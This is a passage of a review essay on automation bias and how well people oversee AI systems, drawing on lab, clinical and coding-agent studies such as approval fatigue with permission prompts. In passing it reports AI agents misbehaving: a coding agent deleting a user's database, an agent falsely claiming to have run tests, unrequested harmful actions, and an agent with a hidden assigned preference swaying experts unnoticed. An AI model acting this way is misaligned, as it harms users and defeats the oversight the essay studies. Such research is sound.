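Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because when an aid's alarm is unreliable but its diagnoses are sound, people should check the alarm and save their effort on the diagnoses. They contrast their result with Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's older finding that distrust spreads from one function of a system to others. But the participants had no evidence that the diagnoses were safe to accept unchecked. They had seen only that the diagnoses had been right so far, and the researchers had told them to check.

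A later experiment tested the same question with 45 people and a week between training and test. One group trained with a fully reliable system, one with a system that missed faults and one with a system that misdiagnosed them. In the test, everyone met both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to be misled by a wrong diagnosis, which agrees with the Berlin result. The differences in trust between the groups also disappeared during the test, much as trust recovered in Berlin.

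The two sets of results agree less on which failure is more dangerous. In the later experiment, wrong diagnoses caused far more errors than missed faults. In the Berlin study, the same was true of people who had met misses in training, but people who had only been warned did about as badly at their first missed alarm as at the wrong diagnosis. This may be because a missed alarm is dangerous mainly the first time. Once people know that silence can be misleading, they can check the readings now and then, whereas a wrong diagnosis gives them a plausible answer just when they are busy with a fault.

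Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of a system and the ways each can fail. For a system with two functions, an alarm and a diagnosis, this takes two kinds of exercise. Such training is much harder to design for a coding agent, because the agent can write faulty code, leave out a step, run a destructive command or misreport what it has done. A reviewer who has practised only on faulty code might become very good at reading code and still believe the agent's false claim that it ran the tests. It is also unclear how people divide such a system into functions, and so which failures they would treat as the same kind.

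### Looking without seeing

Checking more readings would not have helped everyone who followed the wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with 56 participants, 11 of the 18 people who followed it had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues considered whether these people had missed the contradiction or had noticed it and sided with the aid anyway. The timing of their clicks suggested that they had missed it. People who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, as if they had stopped to think, while those who didn't catch it went through the readings at their normal pace.

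The extra time could be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than the cause, so the researchers added a test to the experiment with 88 people. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the participant had to report which readings they had checked and what each had shown.

Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but the screen had shown a much lower flow. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

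Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. These people checked without taking in the result. The drivers in Sweden who watched an obstacle and hit it may have made a related mistake. Memory could explain part of the Berlin result, since someone who has just accepted a diagnosis might misremember the readings to fit it. But people who caught the error rarely misremembered the readings, and the unhurried clicking in the other experiment also points to inattention.

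This changes what a trainer should aim for. Persuading people to trust their own judgement might help with strong automation bias, in which they see the contrary evidence and defer to the machine. It won't help if most of the people who appear to have this bias never took in the evidence. Making them write down what they expect a reading to show before they open it, or record its value afterwards, might help, but these experiments didn't test either method.

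Reichenbach and colleagues do not say which groups the five people who checked everything came from, so we can't tell from their study whether meeting a failure reduces this kind of inattention. The early failure may have helped mainly by making people open the last few readings.

It is also hard to pick out in advance who will miss an error. In the experiment with missed alarms, people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. A supervisor with access to the logs could have guessed who was at risk. But in the experiment with 56 people, those who caught the error and those who missed it differed in the time they spent on each reading only when the aid was wrong.

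### Students, short sessions and simple faults

All the Berlin participants were students who had learned the task a day or two earlier. They had no career in the field, backlog of cases or colleagues waiting for an answer. Professionals have more knowledge to check with, but they may also have to unlearn what years of success with a system have taught them. Manzey and colleagues note that effects of experience usually develop over months and years, whereas a laboratory study has to reproduce them within a couple of hours. The longest run of success the participants saw was 20 diagnoses, which a radiologist with a good diagnostic tool could exceed in a morning.

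The error rates also varied widely between experiments that used nearly the same task. After similar runs of correct diagnoses from the same type of aid, 5 of 14 people followed the first wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 3 of 22 did in another. In the experiment with missed alarms, the error rate across all participants was 74%. Small samples explain some of this variation, and the particular fault may matter too, since people skipped more steps when a diagnosis was complicated to verify. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are therefore much more trustworthy than the individual percentages. Each person also faced only one wrong diagnosis, at the end, so the figures can't show how many errors a given person would catch over a year.

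The faults were unusually easy to verify, because the readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis and training had taught participants which readings to open. A lawyer checking whether a cited case exists is in a similar position. But a programmer reviewing a large change to unfamiliar code may have no short list of things to look at, and the agent may also have written the tests. In such work, seeing a system fail could make people willing to check without teaching them where to look.

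## What happens to clinicians who work with AI advice?

Unlike the Berlin students, clinicians have often practised their task for decades. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how clinicians respond to wrong computer advice.

In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automated advice from medicine, aviation and other fields. In the four medical studies similar enough to combine, clinicians who received wrong advice made the wrong decision 54% of the time, compared with 42% for clinicians without it. The wrong advice did harm, but most of the clinicians who erred with it would probably have erred anyway. To isolate the harm, other studies recorded each clinician's answer before and after the advice. In four of these, clinicians swapped a right answer for a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. The advice often still helped on balance. In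 one of the four, 6% of answers got worse and 12% got better.

Goddard then ran an experiment with 26 British general practitioners. Each chose prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, saw a computer's recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right for 14 patients and wrong for 6. Accuracy rose from about 50% to 58%. The doctors corrected a wrong prescription in 68 of the 364 cases where the advice was right (19%) and changed a right prescription to a wrong one in 27 of the 156 cases where the advice was wrong (17%), so they could barely tell right advice from wrong. At those rates, a system that was right less than about half the time would have lowered their accuracy. Four doctors said afterwards that they had found the system unreliable, but all four had changed answers after seeing its advice.

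Doctors with more years in practice changed their answers less often, but they were not significantly more accurate, either before or after the advice. They seem to have been harder to persuade in general rather than better at spotting bad advice. The experiment was small and few of the invited doctors took part, so this is only weak evidence.

In a 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task, typically when they were making a diagnosis and the computer's answer was hard to verify. The flight-simulator experiments had suggested that people neglect automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Having fewer other duties may therefore help a doctor less than it would help someone watching gauges.

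### Radiologists and a fictitious AI

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the product and chosen its suggestions. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

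| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. Differences in expertise showed only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the best group rated most of the mammograms incorrectly. A hospital with a good AI could therefore track its radiologists' overall accuracy for years without learning which of them could catch the AI's mistakes.

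The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), sometimes falsely. Inexperienced readers gave the falsely marked cases the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

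Expertise seems to have protected people completely here, though with so few readers, one unusual person could change the result. The kind of advice may also matter. An expert can see that a marked vessel is a harmless variant, but a BI-RADS category gives the reader nothing specific to inspect. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helps clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial in the review tested it.

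Clinicians can also make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

Patients can still benefit when radiologists use AI. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, some of which the readers may have missed, were no more common with AI. These results include any harm from automation bias, so they show that a good system can more than make up for it, but they don't measure how large that harm was.

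### Experience with the task or with the AI?

The radiology experiments measured expertise in the task, such as knowing what a tumour looks like on a mammogram, so they don't show whether familiarity with the AI protects people from its mistakes. Familiarity means knowing, for example, that a particular system tends to flag a harmless kind of vessel or miss faint tumours in dense tissue. A radiologist with thirty years of practice has none of this knowledge on the day a hospital installs a new system, while a trainee who has used the system from the first week may have a lot of it despite having little expertise.

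Dratsch and colleagues varied only expertise. Their AI was fictitious, so nobody had used it before, and everyone began with the same ten correct suggestions. The experiment therefore can't show whether radiologists would do better or worse on their thousandth case with a real AI than on their first.

Goddard asked the general practitioners how often they used decision-support software. Those who used it more changed their answers about as often as the others, and did not change significantly more right answers to wrong ones. But Goddard asked about such software in general, and the system in the experiment was new to everyone. Goddard's review had to rely on Bailey's work outside medicine for evidence about familiarity with one particular aid. Bailey found that people monitored a system less well as they got used to it.

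*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, recorded radiologists' experience with mammograms separately from their experience with AI tools. This was partly because a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust any AI. If so, familiarity with one product could make people reject good advice from another. Researchers who combine the two kinds of experience into "years in the job" would miss this effect, and could also mistake the benefit of expertise for a benefit of using the AI.

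### Physicians who had taken the course

Hospitals could instead teach clinicians how AI goes wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had such training. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

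Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference works. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. If the average score covers all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, they lowered scores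 on those cases by about 28 points.

Physicians can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course that includes critical evaluation, even when they are free to ignore the advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the course did nothing against these errors, or they might have lost 30, which would mean it more than halved the damage. To tell which, researchers would have to give sound and flawed advice to untrained physicians too, and compare their loss with that of the trained physicians.

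The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Physicians on their own might also have scored 73%. Another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews gives some reason to think the flawed advice did harm. In that trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model scored 92% by itself. If good advice added as little in Pakistan, most of the 14-point gap was harm from the flawed advice. But the cases and the physicians were different, so this is a guess.

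The GPT-4 result also suggests that training people only to be suspicious is risky. The researchers thought the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they did not test this. A course that made such physicians warier could help them catch more wrong advice but also lead them to reject even more correct advice.

A course can also include practice with an AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. Such practice may teach students little about when to reject a chatbot's suggestions unless someone tells them afterwards which ones were wrong.

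Changing when clinicians see an AI's advice may be easier than changing the clinicians themselves. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Software could hide the suggestion until the clinician has entered a diagnosis. This would at best reduce the problem, since the general practitioners in Goddard's study chose their own prescriptions first and still abandoned 27 correct ones.

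### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A clinician who relies on AI every day might also get worse at the task itself. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found only one study with direct evidence on this, though a single reviewer chose the sources and may have missed other studies.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a wider trial, the system was on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three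 months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

This was an observational study, and other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were also slightly younger, and doctors find far fewer adenomas in younger people. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, but these adjustments can't account for every difference between the two groups. They also had no data on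 how long doctors took to withdraw the scope, which is when most of the inspection happens, so they couldn't tell whether busier clinics rushed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the procedures they did with AI after its introduction. This was more than on the days without AI, but less than the 28.4% from before anyone had it. In a randomised trial of a similar system, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. So either exposure had made the Polish doctors so much worse that AI could not make up for it, or something else about those months lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and add that the same effect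 may have lowered detection in the control groups of the randomised trials, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. But the pattern would be the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

The evidence from colonoscopy is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the result of a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal.

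### Lost skill or lost attention?

Even if the Polish decline was real and the AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months with an AI seems unlikely to have eroded skills that took decades to build. Budzyń and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that the passage of time is an unlikely explanation, partly because the skills of such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. They suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In signal detection terms, that would be a fall in effort rather than in sensitivity. Doctors used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen might search less actively without it.

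In one of several letters the journal later printed about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their skill to other tasks. When a tool reliably spots growths, they write, doctors practise spotting less and can give more attention to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a sensible way to think about a division of labour, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

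Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "deliberate AI-off practice", meaning periods of work or simulation with the system disabled. In another of the letters, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggest something similar for trainees. Yet the Polish doctors already worked without AI in 648 (47%) of their 1,382 later procedures. If the AI did cause the decline, it happened despite a great deal of unaided practice.

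One possible reason is that the doctors lacked the immediate feedback people got during manual control in the flight simulator. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually sees an apparently healthy bowel and moves on to the next patient. Practice sessions where an expert later reviews the recording and points out what the doctor missed might work better than just switching off the AI, though none of these studies tested that.

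### Why an alert reviewer still needs the skill

A warning or a change of routine may restore lost attention, but lost skill is harder to make up for. Take the neutral reviewer from the first section, who has a d′ of 2, catches 84% of faults and wrongly rejects 16% of sound outputs. If the reviewer's skill fades until d′ is 1, but they still read everything carefully and keep a neutral criterion, they catch 69% of faults and reject 31% of sound outputs. They could get back to catching 84% by becoming more suspicious, but then they would reject half of the sound outputs, which a hospital could not sustain for long.

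Loss of skill matters most when the AI misses something. A doctor whose skills have faded can still examine a spot that the AI marks on a scan, look up similar images or ask a colleague, but has to find an unmarked tumour alone. In the eye-tracking study, readers without AI caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. If their unaided detection rate had fallen to 50%, telling them to concentrate harder would at best have let them catch about half of those cancers.

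This loss can also stay hidden while the AI is working. A doctor who can no longer find small adenomas may keep a good detection rate until the system fails. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Performance without AI would show a decline in unaided detection, but not whether clinicians defer to wrong suggestions. To measure that, a hospital needs cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, which it can find in its records or create in a reliance drill.

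Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that people who learn colonoscopy with AI will look for its marks rather than for growths, and never develop the search patterns of a skilled endoscopist. The Polish doctors had decades of experience working without AI, but trainees who have always worked with it have no earlier detection rate that could show a decline. A hospital would have to compare them with colleagues who trained without it.

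## How does supervision of AI models and agents change with experience?

Coding agents leave much better records of supervision than most hospital software. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's database, asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could approve each action or switch on auto-approval, and they could also interrupt the agent. Anthropic can count how often users did each of these.

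Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users chose full auto-approval more often than new users, but also interrupted Claude more often. Full auto-approval rose from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. More experienced users interrupted about 9%.

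### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic thinks users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work, keep watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a person who doesn't have to approve 50 harmless file edits can focus on the actions that matter.

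The same figures also fit a decline in review. A user with auto-approval on doesn't read commands before they run, so they may notice a mistake only from its effects, which is too late if the command deletes a database. Interruptions could rise because more goes wrong without review or, as Anthropic acknowledges, because experienced users take on harder tasks. Some of the growth in auto-approval may also have little to do with trust, because manual approval was the default at the time and people take a while to change their settings.

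The data can't answer this question, because nobody recorded which errors users missed. Interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors users caught. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to do the next step themselves.

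Suppose a third of interruptions correct a fault. In 1,000 turns, new users would then correct about 17 faults and experienced users about 30. If each group faced 100 faults, new users would catch about 17% and experienced users about 30%. But if the experienced users' harder tasks produced 250 faults, they would catch only 12%. New users also stop some faults by refusing permission, which the interruption rate doesn't count.

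Someone can also intervene without catching an error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a language model that supplied planted misinformation. Some of those who relied on it heavily hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably left early, but their sessions still counted in the figures for new users. Even if nobody changed how they worked, auto-approval could rise with experience because the more trusting users stayed. Following each user from their first session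 would remove this problem, but it wouldn't account for the agent's improvement over those months.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among its users as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, but it is hard to judge supervision from the number of interventions without also counting errors.

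Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells the agent and uses these findings to argue against rules that would make people approve every action. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It may be right about that, but to show that experienced users supervise well, it would need to know how many faults they catch.

### Approving 97% of the prompts

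Anthropic has since published much less favourable evidence about how its users supervise AI. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval is more revealing, because it shows they are willing to say no when the agent asks about a whole approach. Plans may be unsuitable more often than commands, or people may read a plan because it affects the next hour of their work but stop reading requests to run commands after seeing dozens of them.

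To measure how often people catch commands known to be dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automatic check, a classifier meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

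| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the automatic check alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the decline in the flight simulator. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, and the testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The experiment also covers only single sessions, so it doesn't show whether someone with many sessions behind them would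 start a new one at 17% or at 5%.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own code, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for ordinary users. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the automatic check. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of prompts, most of them presumably for safe commands. If the testers behaved similarly, late in a long session they were refusing dangerous commands hardly more often than other commands. The automatic check would have scored 100% by blocking every command, but it evidently doesn't do that, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses it, include a block.

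Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and the automatic check themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

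Anthropic again benefits from its conclusion. It published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and it says customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. However, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a moderate bias in the test to explain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if they read those few changes closely, but it is much less reassuring if the request to review one arrives after 50 routine requests.

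Some of the decline in checking may be due to a lack of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. Even a careful person in that position will check a smaller share of the output every month. The study also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, but output doesn't measure how many errors got through.

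### Experts and an agent's hidden preference

Clicking through commands is dull, and people might supervise more actively when a decision calls for their expertise. Anthropic tested this in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts (*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026).

The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. They had to make several choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a random draw decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts were not told. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden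 instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The agent's preference was random, so analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time. When the agent favoured the alternative, analysts chose an option 14% of the time on average, so reversing the agent's preference would have changed about 72% of the choices.

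Most of the analysts didn't notice this influence or didn't think it worth mentioning. KIberblick reports that only 15% referred to the agent when they explained their choices. About half of those surveyed later said that the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's. An employer who asked them how much the agent had swayed them would probably have got the wrong answer.

But these analysts had not missed any errors. Both options were defensible, so taking the agent's suggestion saved time without reducing accuracy. The trial measures deference on close calls, and someone who defers on those might still reject an analysis that is wrong. Such deference can matter in other ways, for example if thousands of analysts use the same agent and it leans the same way for all of them, but it isn't the same as failing to catch misbehaviour. The trial also lasted a single session,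 so it can't show whether people defer more or less after months with an agent.

Professionals do overrule AI in their own jobs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool (2026)* describes an AI system that investigates alerts for a company's security analysts and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Analysts who deleted the recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of the rest of the draft, compared with 97.2% for those who accepted it. Measuring reliance by the share of AI text that people keep would therefore make it look as if these analysts had simply approved the AI's work, even though they rejected its recommendation. The figures don't show whether they were right to reject it.

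### Practised raters and a wrong assistant

Testing whether practice helps people resist bad advice requires tasks with known answers and people who do them repeatedly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They paid people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Some raters worked alone, and others saw output from an AI fact-checker. Depending on the experiment, that output could include the fact-checker's search results, quotations from websites, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

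The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. When its verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and its reasoning did significantly worse than raters without help, which is overreliance in the strict sense. This happened even though the interface warned them in several places that the fact-checker could mislead them. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

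Raters who saw only the AI fact-checker's search results and quotations, without its verdict, did better. When the verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters without help, a difference small enough to be chance.

Jain and colleagues then went back to the same pool of raters, who by now had more practice. Between the first wave and the last, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the practised raters scored 74.1% alone but 70.0% when they saw the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence. In the earlier wave, this kind of help had made no significant difference overall.

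The raters had become much better than the fact-checker on these sentences, yet it still lowered their accuracy. Practice had made them better at checking facts, but they had not been taught where the fact-checker tended to go wrong, and they don't seem to have worked it out for themselves.

Raters could come and go between waves, so the study does not strictly track the same people over time. Weaker raters may have dropped out, which could account for some of the rise in unaided accuracy. The comparison between aided and unaided raters within the last wave is more reliable, because Jain and colleagues ran those experiments at the same time.

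A related experiment covers a wider range of tasks, from reading long documents to detecting deception. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed raters the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised the raters' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

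Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of overreliance, but their headline figures don't establish it. When the model was wrong, raters gained little from its help, as one might expect, but they did no worse than without it. The analysis of individual answers provides better evidence, because raters fixed on the model's first suggestion and discounted the second even when the second was correct. In any case, the assistance mostly helped people adopt right answers and did little to help them catch wrong ones.

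### Does familiarity with AI in general help?

People also bring general experience of AI to a system they have never used. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied the effect of this experience in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least AI background were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most.

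This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make someone a worse overseer than no introduction, by removing their suspicion before they know enough to judge the output. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds at one time instead of following the same people as they learned, and people who study AI in depth may differ from others in ways that also affect how they treat advice.

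*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why familiarity has mixed effects. In its survey of 1,503 Americans in May 2025, people who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its output highly and 2.6 times the odds of believing that it often makes mistakes, compared with people who were unfamiliar with it. Familiar users apparently trust the systems despite knowing that they err, so reminding them that AI makes mistakes would tell them nothing new. However, the survey relied on self-reports and didn't test whether people could find errors.

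### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": using agents damages the abilities needed to oversee them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use an agent must do their own work while checking plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read them. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent rarely needs help, they lose track of what it is doing. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are least able to step in when the agent finally fails. This last point extends an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train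 models on human feedback, so careless approval could teach future models to produce work that only looks acceptable.

The claim about attention has the best support. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many routine prompts, and people in the flight simulator declined in a similar way. The practised raters' unaided accuracy rose across the waves, even though some had used the assistant in between, which is some evidence against the claim about skill. But they also did a lot of fact-checking without the assistant, so their results are weak evidence about a programmer who hasn't written a function alone for a year. The evidence of deskilling in medicine remains disputed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the participants didn't have to catch an agent's mistakes.

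A larger problem is that many people supervised badly before extended use could have made them worse. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The analysts adopted a random preference within an hour. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, restoring people's attention would only bring it back to 17%, and they would still miss most dangerous commands.

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. On Anthropic's figures, replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one could more than triple the catch rate, but the fresh reviewer would still approve about five in six dangerous commands. They also want developers to redesign agents around what a human reviewer can take in. The evidence for this is more encouraging. Raters avoided being misled when they saw sources without a verdict, and users who approve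 nearly every command reject more than a third of plans. Asking people to make fewer, more meaningful decisions could therefore help more than asking them to concentrate harder, provided the agent then follows the plan.

None of this shows how the same person's catch rate changes over a year with one agent. A company that can change the text of a permission prompt could measure this by testing the same users in their first week and again months later. The tests could include safe but unusual commands to measure false alarms.

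## Can people learn where a particular AI goes wrong?

Suppose a lawyer has noticed over a year of using an AI research assistant that it summarises judgments well but often gets their dates wrong. By looking up every date and reading the summaries quickly, the lawyer will probably catch more errors than a colleague who spends the same time checking a random sample. Researchers call this knowledge a mental model of the system, meaning a person's idea of when it is right or wrong.

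If familiarity helps overseers, it most likely does so by teaching them where the AI tends to go wrong. Unlike general suspicion, this knowledge makes them warier only of outputs that are likely to be faulty, so they can catch more faults without raising more false alarms. But they have to learn the AI's pattern of errors first, and the practised raters who became better than their AI fact-checker on difficult sentences apparently never learned it.

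### Which error patterns people can learn

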